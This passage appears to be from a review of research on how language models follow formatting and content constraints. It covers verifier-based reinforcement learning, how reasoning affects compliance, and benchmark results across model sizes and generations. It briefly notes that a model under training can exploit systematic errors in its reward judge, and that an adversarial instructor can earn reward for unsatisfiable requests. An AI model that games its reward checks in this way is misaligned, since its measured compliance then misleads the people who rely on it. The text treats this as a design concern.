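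The quality of the judge mattered as much as its presence. Replacing QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a larger model without a reasoning stage, lowered the IFEval score from 84.5% to 76.9%. But QwQ-32B ran on eight processors, and computing the rewards took about 80% of the training time, so the researchers trained a smaller judge on 130,000 of QwQ-32B's verdicts. The smaller judge ran on one processor and brought the IFEval score to 80.0%.

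Training with VerIF raised the instruction-tuned model's AlpacaEval score from 7.9% to 22.0%, so it seems to avoid the loss of answer quality that Pyatkin and colleagues observed. But the starting score was very low, and the finished Tülu 3 8B, which had also been through DPO, scored 39.9% in the same experiments. Tülu 3 8B also met more of the individual constraints in FollowBench than the VerIF model, 70.3% compared with 68.6%, although it scored almost 5 points lower on IFEval. Training with a judge that checks constraints can improve constraint following without making up for a lack of general preference training.

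*AdvancedIF* (2025) extends the idea to requests whose requirements people or models have written out as rubric items. Its training method, RIFL, generates a rubric for each complex instruction, trains a separate model to verify responses against rubrics, and uses the verifier's judgments as the reward. Like the small judge in VerIF, the verifier gets its own training because the model being trained can exploit any systematic error in it. The paper reports significant gains in instruction following and tests each component of the method separately.

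Training models to follow more constraints at once requires instructions that contain many of them. *RECAST* (2025) describes a method for generating such instructions and a dataset, RECAST-30K, with many different constraints in each one. Its reinforcement learning stage, RLVC, makes use of the fact that each constraint can be verified separately. The paper reports that this substantially improves how well models satisfy many constraints together while preserving their general abilities. A fractional reward is useful for very long lists because responses rarely satisfy every constraint.

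### Making the requests harder as the model improves

A fixed set of requests becomes less useful during training, because once every response in a group passes, all the advantages are zero. Ren and colleagues' method, SEIF, generates new requests that match the model's current ability.

Training starts with two copies of the same model. One copy, the instructor, adds constraints to simple requests, and the other, the follower, tries to meet them. A frozen copy of the follower judges whether each constraint is met, and the follower's reward is the share met, A. The instructor's reward is 1 − A, so it is higher when the follower meets fewer constraints. The two copies take turns training.

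An instructor with that reward could write contradictory requests, such as one for three paragraphs in a single line. Another frozen copy of the follower therefore filters out invalid requests, which earn the instructor nothing. If this copy doesn't recognize a contradiction, the instructor gets the full reward for a request that nobody could satisfy.

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, all-pass rate | IFEval, loose | CFBench | FollowBench |
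|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73.9% | 47.0% | 55.1% |
| Instructor fixed | 75.9% | 48.0% | 56.1% |
| SEIF after three rounds | 78.6% | 51.0% | 59.0% |

The gains are modest, and more than half of them depend on the improving instructor. Still, all five models that Ren and colleagues trained, which had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, improved on IFEval and FollowBench, by 2.0 to 5.8 points. On a test of constraints in tasks for AI agents, the gains were 3.7 to 6.3 points. Training on generated requests therefore also raised scores on tests that the researchers had not built the requests to imitate.

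The VerIF model scored higher than the SEIF-trained Qwen model on IFEval (87.1% compared with 78.6%) but lower on CFBench (41.0% compared with 51.0%). The two started from different models, so this isn't a fair comparison of the methods. Peng and colleagues had also reported a CFBench score of 72.0% for the VerIF model, 31 points higher than Ren and colleagues measured.

### What the training changes in the model

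Reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the model already sometimes produces. In tests by Peng and colleagues, two instruction-tuned models were over 20 percentage points more likely to satisfy an IFEval prompt at least once in 64 attempts than in a single attempt. Both could often write a response that met every constraint but didn't do so reliably, which leaves room for rewards to improve them.

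Wei and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, either on constraints or on mathematics, and compared their next-token probabilities before and after training. The probabilities changed most at the first token of the response. At the 10% of positions where they changed most, 89% to 99% of the trained models' top choices had already been among the three most probable tokens before training. So training mostly changed which token the models picked from those they already ranked highly.

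The first token of an answer to a mathematics problem was an exception. After constraint training, the models favoured openings that had previously ranked around 15th or 18th, with average probabilities of 1.9% and 0.4%. They increasingly stated an answer straight away instead of first working through the problem. Constraint checks may encourage this because they cover the whole response, and any working adds words and lines that can break a rule.

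The change made the constraint-trained model worse at problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. For every number of attempts tested, from 4 to 32, the model became less likely to find a correct answer at least once. When the researchers imposed a different kind of opening during generation, the chance of finding a correct answer also changed. This suggests that the model had lost its tendency to start with the steps more than its ability to carry them out.

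Pyatkin and colleagues found a much smaller effect. The constraint-trained Tülu model's GSM8K score fell from 84.3% to 83.2%. GSM8K is much easier than AIME, and the version in *Tülu 3* includes eight step-by-step solutions in the prompt. Those examples may lead the model to show its working even if training has made that less likely.

The order of training also matters, because GRPO learns only from groups of attempts that include both successes and failures. Wei and colleagues trained a model first on constraints and then on mathematics. At the switch, 33.6% of the mathematics problems had mixed results across 32 attempts, but after 20 more steps only 1.6% did. The model solved 47.7% of the problems every time and failed 50.8% every time, so it could learn almost nothing more from them.

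Training on mathematics first caused the opposite problem, because later training on constraints sharply reduced the mathematics score. A stronger penalty for drifting preserved that score but made the gains on constraints smaller. Wei and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the exact figures may vary, but none of the penalties they tried kept the full gains on both tasks.

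## What reasoning before the answer changes

Rewarding models for meeting constraints led some to answer without working through the problem first. Reasoning models instead generate up to several thousand tokens of thinking before the final answer. Two studies from 2025 linked reasoning to lower compliance, while a 2026 study found that thinking raised the all-pass rate by more than ten points. The studies compared different things, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Thinking tends to help with some counting constraints and with overall structure, but to harm compliance with exact details such as a ban on commas. It can also raise scores more on tests that a model mostly fails without it.

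### Two studies that found harm

In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on IFEval and ComplexBench with and without a prompt to reason step by step before answering. They used temperature 0 and measured the share of constraints met, applying the loose rule on IFEval. The step-by-step prompt lowered IFEval scores for 13 of the models and ComplexBench scores for all 14. On IFEval, Llama 3 8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell only from 90.6% to 90.2%.

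Most of these models were not specially trained to reason before answering. Li and colleagues tested built-in thinking with two comparisons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.4 points lower on IFEval and 0.8 points lower on ComplexBench with thinking on than with it off. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 1.9 points lower on IFEval and 0.1 points lower on ComplexBench than DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without thinking, although the two also differ in training. The large drops therefore show what happens when a prompt makes an ordinary model reason aloud, and provide little evidence about models trained to think.

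The researchers also read the responses in which reasoning changed the outcome. Reasoning helped models produce valid JSON or use the letter "q" six times. It hurt when a model planned the content but neglected a simple rule, or added material meant to help, such as an English translation in a response that had to be entirely in another language. The researchers also measured attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token when it generates the next one. After reasoning, models gave less weight to the words that stated the constraints. This may explain part of the drop, but the measurement doesn't show that lower attention caused the failures.

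Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, looked at training instead. Their test, MathIF, has 420 mathematics problems, from primary-school exercises to AIME. Each problem comes with one, two or three constraints that a program can check, such as answering in fewer than 500 words or without commas. They ran 23 reasoning models at temperature 1.0. The best, Qwen3-14B, met every constraint in only 50.7% of its responses.

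According to Fu and colleagues, training models to reason improves their mathematics but makes them worse at following constraints, especially as the reasoning gets longer. They suggest that a long chain of reasoning makes the request harder to follow because it puts more text between the request and the answer. Limiting the length of the reasoning improved compliance but lowered accuracy in mathematics. Of the 23 models, 21 also solved fewer problems when the prompt included constraints, with Qwen3-14B falling from 71.4% to 64.3%.

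This trade-off doesn't appear in a comparison of the 23 models. The three that solved the most problems without constraints were also among the four that complied most often. The case for a trade-off therefore rests on how reasoning training changes a single base model. Training that rewards only correct answers can make a model less compliant than it was, whether or not thinking itself interferes with compliance.

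### A study that found large gains

Xu and colleagues tested how thinking affects scores on the program-checked part of ComplexIF, which has one to three constraints per conversation. Switching thinking on raised the all-pass rate from 16.0% to 28.0% for Qwen3.5 9B and from 22.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3.5 27B. GPT-OSS 120B always reasons, so they varied its effort setting instead. It scored 12.7% at low effort, 16.5% at medium and 23.1% at high.

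Thinking added 12 to 15 points for Qwen3.5, whereas going from the 4B model to the 27B model without thinking added about 7. Thinking also made the average response about eight times as long, increasing it from about 700 tokens to between 5,300 and 6,100. GPT-OSS 120B went from 767 tokens at low effort to 4,088 at high effort.

The researchers used each mode's recommended sampling settings, so the Qwen3.5 runs with thinking on also had a higher temperature (1.0 instead of 0.7). Without thinking, temperature made little difference, since the two models scored 15.8% and 22.2% at temperature 0. With thinking on, Qwen3.5 9B fell into repetition at temperature 0 and used up its 32,000-token allowance on 72.9% of the tasks. This happened on only 2.1% with the recommended settings, which include a penalty for repeating tokens. Running both modes at temperature 0 to make the comparison fair could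 easily have suggested that thinking makes compliance much worse.

### The same weights with thinking on and off

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, tested each model with thinking on and off, using the same weights and IFEval prompts and changing only the signal that switches thinking. He removed the thinking before scoring and ran every model at temperature 0. His main experiments used five sizes of Qwen3, and he repeated the comparison on four Hunyuan models from Tencent.

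| IFEval, strict all-pass rate | Thinking off | Thinking on | Prompts that changed from fail to pass | Prompts that changed from pass to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.5% | 59.0% | 8.3% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.0% | 70.6% | 5.5% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.0% | 73.8% | 5.2% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.5% | 76.0% | 4.8% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.2% | 73.9% | 4.6% | 6.8% |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | 48.1% | 49.7% | 13.1% | 11.3% |
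| Hunyuan-4B | 61.4% | 64.7% | 12.6% | 9.1% |
| Hunyuan-7B | 63.4% | 63.4% | 11.8% | 11.6% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 71.0% | 72.5% | 10.4% | 8.5% |

Qwen3's scores fell by 0.55 to 3.52 points, while Hunyuan's stayed level or rose by up to 3.33. These net changes were small, but the outcome changed on 10% to 20% of prompts for Qwen3 and 19% to 24% for Hunyuan. Some of those changes are probably due to chance, because any difference in how a response begins can change the outcome in a borderline case. The direction of the Qwen3 result was the same when Senthil Kumar repeated those runs with two other random seeds.

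### Better structure, worse detail

The changes follow a pattern by type of constraint. Senthil Kumar sorted IFEval's 25 types into three groups according to how thinking affected Qwen3.

- Five types, which he calls "Planning", improved or held steady. They cover the number of words, the frequency of a letter, the numbers of highlighted sections and placeholders, and a paragraph count combined with a required first word.
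- Nine types, which he calls "Precision", got worse. They include writing only in capitals or only in lower case, avoiding commas, putting the response in quotation marks, ending with a fixed phrase and repeating the request word for word.
- The other eleven showed no steady direction. Plain counts of sentences and paragraphs are among them, so thinking didn't improve counting in general.

The groups were formed from Qwen3's own results, so Qwen3 was bound to show the split. All four Hunyuan models, whose results were not used to form the groups, showed it too. Thinking raised their average success on the first group by 10.6 to 20.1 points and lowered it on the second by 5.3 to 9.6 points.

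Thinking could help a model meet a word count because it can write a draft, count the words and try again before it answers. It can't change tokens in the answer once it has generated them. In Chen and Wan's 2023 experiments, Llama 2 tracked the length of finished sentences far better than it wrote sentences to a set length, which suggests why this would work. A model can follow a ban on commas without a draft, but it has to avoid a common character at every step, so each extra sentence gives it another chance to use one.

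Longer answers seem to account for most of the loss. Over all pairs of Qwen3 responses, thinking lowered success on the second group by 8.5 points. Among pairs of similar length, it lowered success by only 1.6 to 2.3 points, depending on how closely the lengths had to match. In the four larger models, the median answer was 2 to 9 words shorter with thinking, but the mean was 11 to 34 words longer, so a minority of answers must have become much longer. Matching by length excludes those answers, and whatever made them long may have caused other errors too.

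The thinking text gives little evidence that the models had lost track of the rules. Senthil Kumar used a small search model to score how closely passages of thinking matched each constraint. In the first group, these scores had almost no correlation with success (about 0.02). The average score was highest in the 39 cases where thinking had turned a pass into a failure. A model can apparently write at length about a rule in its thinking and still break it, although these scores are only a rough measure of reasoning.

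He also tested whether the failures were already present before the model generated anything. When a model reads a prompt, each layer computes internal values for every token. For constraints that passed in one mode and failed in the other, he copied the values of one component in one layer from the passing run into the failing run, then generated the response again. At least one copy repaired the failure in 52% of cases for exact form, but only 31% for counting and structure. The lower figure fits the idea that thinking helps with structure through the text it generates, since copying prompt values can't replace that text. However, the comparison is uneven because the exact-form failures occurred with thinking on and the others with thinking off.

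The responses that Li and colleagues read broadly fit this pattern, with capitals in lower-case tasks, stray commas and text added after a fixed ending. However, they found that reasoning helped models put a response in quotation marks, whereas Qwen3 got worse at this, and that reasoning led models to exceed word limits. The effect on a particular constraint may therefore depend on the model and on whether the reasoning comes from a prompt or from training.

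### Whether the results really conflict

| Comparison | Score | Temperature | Change with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, step-by-step prompt | IFEval, per-constraint | 0 | −16.2 to +3.4 points |
| Li and colleagues, built-in thinking, two pairs | IFEval, per-constraint | 0 | −0.4 and −1.9 points |
| Senthil Kumar, Qwen3 | IFEval, all-pass | 0 | −3.5 to −0.6 points |
| Senthil Kumar, Hunyuan | IFEval, all-pass | 0 | 0 to +3.3 points |
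| Xu and colleagues, Qwen3.5 | ComplexIF, all-pass | 0.7 off, 1.0 on | +12.0 and +15.3 points |
| Xu and colleagues, GPT-OSS 120B, low to high effort | ComplexIF, all-pass | 0.6 | +10.4 points |

If we exclude step-by-step prompts, built-in thinking changes IFEval scores by less than four points in either direction. It adds 10 to 15 points on ComplexIF, and this larger effect needs explaining.

A model's starting score could account for much of the difference. Let a be the all-pass rate without thinking, h the share of failures that thinking repairs and b the share of passes that it breaks. Then:

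net change = h · (1 − a) − b · a

Without thinking, Qwen3-32B failed 23.8% of IFEval prompts. Thinking fixed about 19% of those failures (4.6 of 23.8 points) but broke about 9% of the responses that had passed (6.8 of 76.2 points). At these rates, thinking lowers the score of any model that starts above 68% and raises the score of any model that starts below. Qwen3.5 27B started at 22.3% on ComplexIF, so the same rates would give it a net gain of 13 points. The measured gain was 15.3. Thinking could therefore fix and break responses at the same rates on both tests, yet lower scores on IFEval and raise them substantially on ComplexIF.

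The match is partly luck. The repair rate on ComplexIF could be quite different, because its tasks are much harder. Chance changes also inflate both h and b on IFEval without producing any net gain elsewhere. Room for improvement can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen3-1.7B started with the lowest score of the five Qwen3 models and lost the most.

The kinds of constraint probably matter too. Thinking made Qwen3 worse at following nine of IFEval's 25 constraint types. ComplexIF takes its constraints from IFBench, where many rules require coordination across the text, such as starting each sentence with the last word of the previous one. Thinking should help with such rules. But IFBench also has rules about exact copying, and Xu and colleagues give only overall scores for the thinking runs, so their results can't confirm this explanation.

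Newer models may make better use of thinking, especially if their training rewarded compliance in the final answer. Release dates only partly support this explanation. Qwen3 is from 2025 and Qwen3.5 is from 2026, but GPT-OSS 120B, also from 2025, gained 10 points from extra effort. Temperature may also matter. If some Qwen3 runs at temperature 0 got stuck in repetition, as Qwen3.5 9B did, the IFEval results would understate the value of thinking. But Qwen3 can't have got stuck nearly as often as Qwen3.5 9B, because it still passed 59% to 76% of the prompts with thinking on.

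Running the same models on both tests, with thinking on and off and the same sampling settings, would help separate these explanations. None of these studies did so. For now, difficulty and the mix of constraints are better-supported explanations than the models' dates.

### Planning, checking and trying again

Xu and colleagues suggest that thinking lets a model plan a response around its constraints and check it before answering. Vasileva tested planning and checking separately, and also tested simple retries, on CSE, the test with up to twelve constraints. Each experiment used three models.

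Planning made no clear difference. Vasileva told the models to write a plan first and compared them with a control that had the same token allowance but no such instruction. With each added constraint, the per-constraint rate fell on average to 95.2% of its previous value with planning and 94.8% without. The half-success count (k*) didn't change consistently, and the strongest model did slightly worse with planning. Two of the models followed the planning instruction every time and the third did so in 56% of responses, so failure to follow the instruction doesn't explain the result.

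For self-correction, each model was asked to check and revise its own response. This raised the all-pass rate by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 points for GPT-5.5, but had no effect for Claude Opus 4.7. Best-of-five retries, in which a request counts as solved if any of five responses passes, raised the rate by up to 22 to 24 points for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. Vasileva estimates that each method adds one or two constraints to k*. Retries are useful in practice only if something can identify the response that passed.

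Together with the ComplexIF results, this suggests that checking a draft helps more than planning one. Li and colleagues found mixed support for this when they asked models to review their reasoning and answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 74.3% on IFEval with this review, up from 63.6% when it answered directly. But on ComplexBench, which has more complicated requests, all three Claude models, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 70B scored lower with the review than when they answered directly.

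Another remedy is to reason only when it is likely to help. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to decide this for each request. It recovered most of the accuracy lost on IFEval with the step-by-step prompt, bringing Llama 3 8B from 59.0% back to 69.7%. But 10 of the 13 models listed still scored lower than they did without reasoning.

### Why failures repeat

If a model has the same chance p of passing every request, and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N attempts passes is:

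1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each attempt independently had a 33% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 87% of the time, a gain of about 54 points. In CSE, the best gains were only about two-fifths of what independent attempts would give. Nearly all of the five responses differed in wording, but they kept failing on the same requests.

This happens when the chance of success varies from one request to another. Suppose a model has a two-thirds chance on half the requests and no chance on the rest. Its average is still 33%, but five attempts raise it only to 50%, because retries never succeed on the second half. New wording doesn't help if the model consistently miscounts characters, for example, or can't reconcile two of the rules. Some requests may also be close to impossible.

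Vasileva argues that a model can fail the same request repeatedly even if its misses within each response are independent. That is true when the model misses one very hard constraint every time but still meets the others. But if a request makes several constraints hard at once, the misses are no longer independent.

### Room to finish the answer

A model's reasoning counts toward the same output limit as its answer. If the model reaches the limit while still reasoning, the user gets no answer, and every constraint that requires some content fails.

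In CSE, Claude Opus 4.7 ranked tenth of 15 models with a limit of 4,096 tokens and second with 16,384. Vasileva used the higher limit for Opus in the main results but kept the other 14 models at 4,096, so the ranking isn't an equal comparison. The lower limit may have reduced the other models' scores too. In the control for the planning experiment, a higher token limit without any planning raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's half-success count from three to five, and the share of its per-constraint rate that it kept with each added constraint rose from 73.0% to 87.7%.

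Part of the decline that CSE attributes to the number of constraints may therefore come from answers that were cut off at the token limit, at least for models that think at length. The average Qwen3.5 response in the ComplexIF thinking runs was longer than 4,096 tokens. The same problem could affect MathIF, where Fu and colleagues allowed 16,384 tokens and found lower compliance on AIME problems than on primary-school ones. Harder problems lead to longer reasoning, and a response that is cut off can't end with a required phrase.

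### Constraints on the reasoning itself

A user can also place requirements on the thinking, such as that it be in French or under a certain length. These matter to people who read the reasoning to check an answer, or who pay for every token of it. Scores for the final answer don't measure whether the model meets these requirements. Senthil Kumar, for instance, deletes the thinking before he applies IFEval's checks, so a model that uses commas in its thinking can still pass the check that the answer has none.

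*ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that large reasoning models fail to follow instructions during their reasoning. A model that keeps to a requested language or length in its answer may therefore ignore the same requirement in its reasoning.

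## How compliance changed with model size and from release to release

Newer models usually satisfy constraints more often than older models of similar size, and larger models usually do better than smaller ones of the same generation. In the clearest comparisons, compliance improved more with a new generation than with extra size. But the gain from one release to the next can depend heavily on the test. GPT-5.5 is 2 points ahead of GPT-5.4 on IFBench, but 41 points ahead of GPT-5.4 Pro on CSE.

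### Scores from 2023 to 2026

The table gives all-pass rates unless it says otherwise.

| Published | Test | Scoring and settings | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | IFEval | Strict | PaLM 2 S 43.1%, GPT-4 76.9% |
| December 2025 | IFEval, corrected prompts | Strict, reasoning on where available | GPT-3.5-turbo (November 2023 version) 61.6%, Llama 3.3 70B 92.1%, GPT-5 95.9% |
| December 2025 | IFEval++ | Share of prompts passed in all ten versions, same settings | GPT-3.5-turbo 27.9%, Llama 3.3 70B 71.0%, GPT-5 78.4% |
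| May 2026 | IFBench, Artificial Analysis's run | Overall score, highest reasoning effort for GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 between 54.3% and 58.6%, GPT-5.5 75.9%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 77.1%, Grok 4.20 82.9% |
| August 2026 | CSE, one to twelve constraints | Strict, output limit of 4,096 tokens (16,384 for Opus 4.7) | Llama 3.1 405B 12.4%, Claude Opus 4.6 31.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 39.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 49.6%, GPT-5.5 64.2% |
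| 2026 | IFBench, Xu and colleagues' run | Strict, thinking off | Qwen3.5 27B 44.0%, Gemma 4 31B 51.0% |
| 2026 | ComplexIF, one to three constraints | Strict, thinking off | Qwen3 32B 11.9%, Qwen3.6 27B 28.8% |
| 2026 | ComplexIF, one to three constraints | Strict, thinking on | Claude Opus 4.6 31.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 48.4% |

These rows don't form a single curve, because the later tests are harder than IFEval, and even the CSE row mixes two output limits.

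None of these results covers the newest models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4), so the table describes the generation before them.

### How IFEval ran out of room

Dong and colleagues measured the longest rise in compliance on a single test, running two OpenAI models on the same corrected IFEval prompts. The failure rate fell by about nine-tenths, from 38.4% for the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5-turbo to 4.1% for GPT-5.

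GPT-5 has the highest score of the 46 models, about 96%, and fails about 22 of the 541 prompts. That is too few failures to rank the best models reliably, because the sampling error at that score is about 1.7 points in either direction and the next highest score is 95.6%. More than a dozen models score above 90%.

Some of the rise may come from developers training models directly on IFEval's constraint types, as the Allen Institute for AI did with Tülu 3. Two later tests check for this, IFEval++ by varying the prompts while keeping the constraint types, and IFBench by using different constraint types.

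### Small changes to the same request

Dong and colleagues built IFEval++ by having a language model write nine variants of every IFEval prompt. One of the original prompts is for a blog post of at least 400 words about sleeping well.

- Three variants only reword the request.
- Three add another constraint, such as plain text with a blank line between paragraphs. The program doesn't check the added constraint, only the original ones.
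- Three change a value in the constraint, for example to around 450 words. If the constraint has no value to change, they change the task instead.

A model passes a group only if it passes the original and all nine variants. Reliable@10 is Dong and colleagues' name for the share of groups a model passes.

| Share of IFEval++ groups passed | GPT-3.5-turbo (November 2023) | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
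| Original prompt only | 61.6% | 92.1% | 95.9% |
| Original and three rewordings | 48.4% | 88.9% | 90.4% |
| Original and three with an added constraint | 41.0% | 80.0% | 86.5% |
| Original and three with a changed value or task | 37.8% | 80.6% | 88.7% |
| All ten | 27.9% | 71.0% | 78.4% |

GPT-5 passed the original prompt but failed at least one variant in 17.5% of groups, or about 95 of the 541. A single miss in nine variants fails the group, so the share of variants it failed may be much smaller. If each of those groups contained only one failed variant, those failures would make up about 2% of all variants. Having to pass ten prompts instead of one also lowers the score. If GPT-5 passed each version independently 95.9% of the time, it would pass all ten in 66% of groups. It actually passed all ten in 78.4%, so its failures are concentrated in certain groups.

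Errors in the variants could also explain some failures. If 1% of the variants were flawed, about 9% of groups would contain at least one flawed prompt. Dong and colleagues screened the variants with GPT-5-mini, which had caught 99.9% of 3,000 deliberately flawed examples. They also cite GPT-5's score as evidence that most cases are valid, but it is good evidence only for the 78.4% of groups that GPT-5 passed.

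All three models passed fewer groups with an added constraint than with rewordings alone, by 4 to 9 points, although the program checked the same constraints in both cases. This suggests that adding a constraint makes the original ones slightly harder to follow, even when it is compatible with them. For GPT-5, the difference was only 3.9 points over three variants.

Changing the word limit in a prompt can make a model fail even when the new limit is easier to meet. In a pilot experiment, Dong and colleagues took 48 IFEval prompts that specify a word count and tested Qwen3-8B with counts from 50 to 800 in steps of 10. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make the model fail many prompts, although any response that meets the first limit also meets the second. A model's success on one such prompt is therefore partly luck, and an IFEval score averages over many such prompts.

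IFEval++ separates strong models much better than IFEval does. Among models that score above 90% on IFEval, the share of prompts passed in all ten versions ranges from about 62% to 78%. The ranking also changes, with Gemma 3 27B placing 17th of 26 open models on IFEval, at 84.3%, but seventh on IFEval++, at 61.6%. The gap between generations is larger too. GPT-5 leads GPT-3.5-turbo by 34 points on IFEval and by about 50 on IFEval++.

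### IFBench scores above 80%

The IFBench scores above 80% come from Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests models. In May 2026, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which created IFBench, published some of these scores in a post about why Artificial Analysis uses the test. Two xAI models score highest, Grok 4.20 with 82.9% and Grok 4.3 with 81.3%.

Scores cluster by developer. Three Google models score between 77.1% and 78.0%, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 reach 73.9% and 75.9% at their highest reasoning effort. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude 4.5 Haiku score between 54.3% and 58.6%. Yet Opus 4.7 ties with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of different abilities. A model can therefore match its rivals in general ability and still score almost 20 points lower on unfamiliar constraints.

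Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis says most tests in the index saturate within about six months, but IFBench has not. He gives two reasons: developers put much of their post-training into coding and tool use, which does little for instruction following, and IFBench covers too wide a range of constraints for narrow training to work well. The gap between Opus 4.7's two scores fits the first reason. But the experiments with Tülu 3 8B showed that training directly on constraints can raise IFBench scores, so the clusters may partly reflect how much of that training each developer did, although the scores alone can't confirm this.

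These results are also far above those from Xu and colleagues, who ran IFBench on seven open models with thinking off and got strict all-pass rates of 28.3% to 51.0%. Scoring rules explain little of the gap. Ai2 doesn't specify in its post whether its scores are strict or loose, but the loose rule added only 0.7 to 6 points in Xu and colleagues' run. No model appears in both sets of results, and the reasoning settings also differ, so it's impossible to tell from them how much of the gap comes from the models and how much from the reasoning settings.

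With at most two constraints per IFBench prompt, even a score of 82.9% says little about long lists.

### Larger models of the same generation

The effect of size is easiest to isolate in open model families, where a developer releases several sizes at about the same time. The table compares all-pass rates within such families. None of the models used thinking.

| Test | Smaller model | Larger model | Gain in points |
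|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Qwen3 1.7B, 62.5% | Qwen3 32B, 76.2% | 13.7 |
| IFBench | Qwen3.5 4B, 28.3% | Qwen3.5 27B, 44.0% | 15.7 |
| ComplexIF, checked by program | Qwen3.5 4B, 14.8% | Qwen3.5 27B, 22.2% | 7.4 |
| ComplexIF, rubric items | Qwen3.5 4B, 53.0% | Qwen3.5 27B, 63.7% | 10.7 |
| ComplexIF, checked by program | Gemma 4 12B, 23.5% | Gemma 4 31B, 27.5% | 4.0 |
| CSE | Llama 3.1 70B, 11.6% | Llama 3.1 405B, 12.4% | 0.8 |

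Extra size helps, but with diminishing returns. On IFEval, Qwen3 gains 10.5 points between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and only 3.2 more between 4 and 32 billion. The 14B model scores slightly higher than the 32B one. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, which had reasoning turned on, Qwen3-14B also passed more IFEval++ groups than Qwen3-32B, though it did slightly worse on the original prompts.

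Going from 4B to 27B multiplies Qwen3.5's score by about 1.5 on both IFBench and the program-checked part of ComplexIF, although the absolute gain is twice as large on IFBench. The ratio is roughly the same at each number of constraints in ComplexIF, where the rate rises from 19.7% to 30.2% with one constraint and from 7.0% to 11.2% with three. The larger model therefore still loses nearly as large a share of its score as constraints are added. The three-constraint figures come from only 215 tasks, so their ratio is uncertain.

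Llama 3.1 405B has almost six times as many parameters as the 70B version but scores less than a point higher on CSE, a difference within sampling error. Given a single constraint, the 405B model meets it 62.4% of the time and the 70B model 56.2%. With two constraints, each model meets both less than half the time. With twelve, the 405B model meets 37.3% of the constraints and the 70B model 36.3%.

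Vasileva argues more broadly that scale doesn't predict how well models combine constraints. One of her examples is Gemini 3.1 Pro, which ranks second with a single constraint but eleventh by overall per-constraint rate, behind the lighter Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which ranks third. This is weak evidence about scale because Gemini 3.1 Pro left out the required answer tags in more than half of its responses, which lowered its scores, and it still had a higher all-pass rate than Flash-Lite (39.4% against 24.1%). The two Llama models, which always used the tags, support her claim better.

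On IFBench, however, the two Gemini models score almost the same, with 77.1% for Pro and 77.2% for Flash-Lite. Claude 4.5 Haiku, from Anthropic's smallest line of models, also scores within about 4 points of Opus 4.7, from its largest. Google and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of these models, which may also differ in training, so these comparisons show the effect of size less clearly than those between open models.

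Total parameter count can also be misleading. Qwen3.5 35B-A3B has more parameters than Qwen3.5 27B but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token. It scores about 2 points lower on each part of ComplexIF and 7.3 points lower on IFBench.

A smaller model can outperform a larger one if it gets several attempts and a program can pick out a response that passes. Dong and colleagues sampled several responses to each prompt and counted a group of ten prompt versions as passed if every version had at least one passing response. With three samples per prompt, Qwen3-4B did better than Llama 3.3 70B with one.

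### Newer models of similar size

Many recent models reason before answering, unlike most older ones, so a comparison between generations can easily measure the effect of reasoning instead of an improvement in basic compliance. Two open model families avoid this problem.

Llama 3.3 70B passed 71.0% of IFEval++ groups, compared with 57.1% for the older Llama 3.1 70B, although the two models have the same number of parameters and neither is a reasoning model. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to training methods. Llama 3.3 70B was the most reliable of the 26 open models they tested, ahead of every open reasoning model.

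Xu and colleagues ran three generations of Qwen models with thinking off.

| All-pass rate, thinking off | ComplexIF, checked by program | ComplexIF, rubric items | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 11.9% | 55.4% | not tested |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 22.2% | 63.7% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 28.8% | 64.0% | 43.3% |

Over these generations, the compliance rate on program-checked tasks more than doubled, even though the models became slightly smaller. Moving from Qwen3 32B to Qwen3.5 27B alone raised the rate by 10.3 points, more than the 7.4-point difference between the 4B and 27B versions of Qwen3.5.

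Qwen3.6 improved more narrowly, gaining 6.6 points over Qwen3.5 on the program-checked part of ComplexIF but almost nothing on rubric items. Its IFBench score is slightly lower, which is surprising because ComplexIF takes its program-checked constraints from IFBench. IFBench has only 300 prompts, so each score has a margin of error of about 5.6 points, but the same proportional improvement on IFBench would have brought Qwen3.6 to about 57%, well outside that margin. ComplexIF places the constraints in a conversation, so Qwen3.6 may have become better at following them in that setting without becoming better at the constraints themselves.

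Claude Sonnet improved much less from one release to the next. On the program-checked part of ComplexIF, with thinking on, Sonnet 4.5 scored 25.6% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 26.2%, a difference of seven or eight tasks out of 1,245. The newer model did better with one constraint (37.5% compared with 34.9%) but slightly worse with two and three. On rubric items, Sonnet's score rose from 69.7% to 71.5%.

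Empty responses lowered all the Claude scores, because ComplexIF counts them as failures. Xu and colleagues' counts imply that Opus 4.6 and both Sonnet models returned nothing on the same 74 or more program-checked tasks. Some providers filter certain prompts, which could be the reason. Leaving those tasks out would raise each model's score by about 2 points but hardly change the gap between the two Sonnet models, so the newer Sonnet does not seem to have improved on this test.

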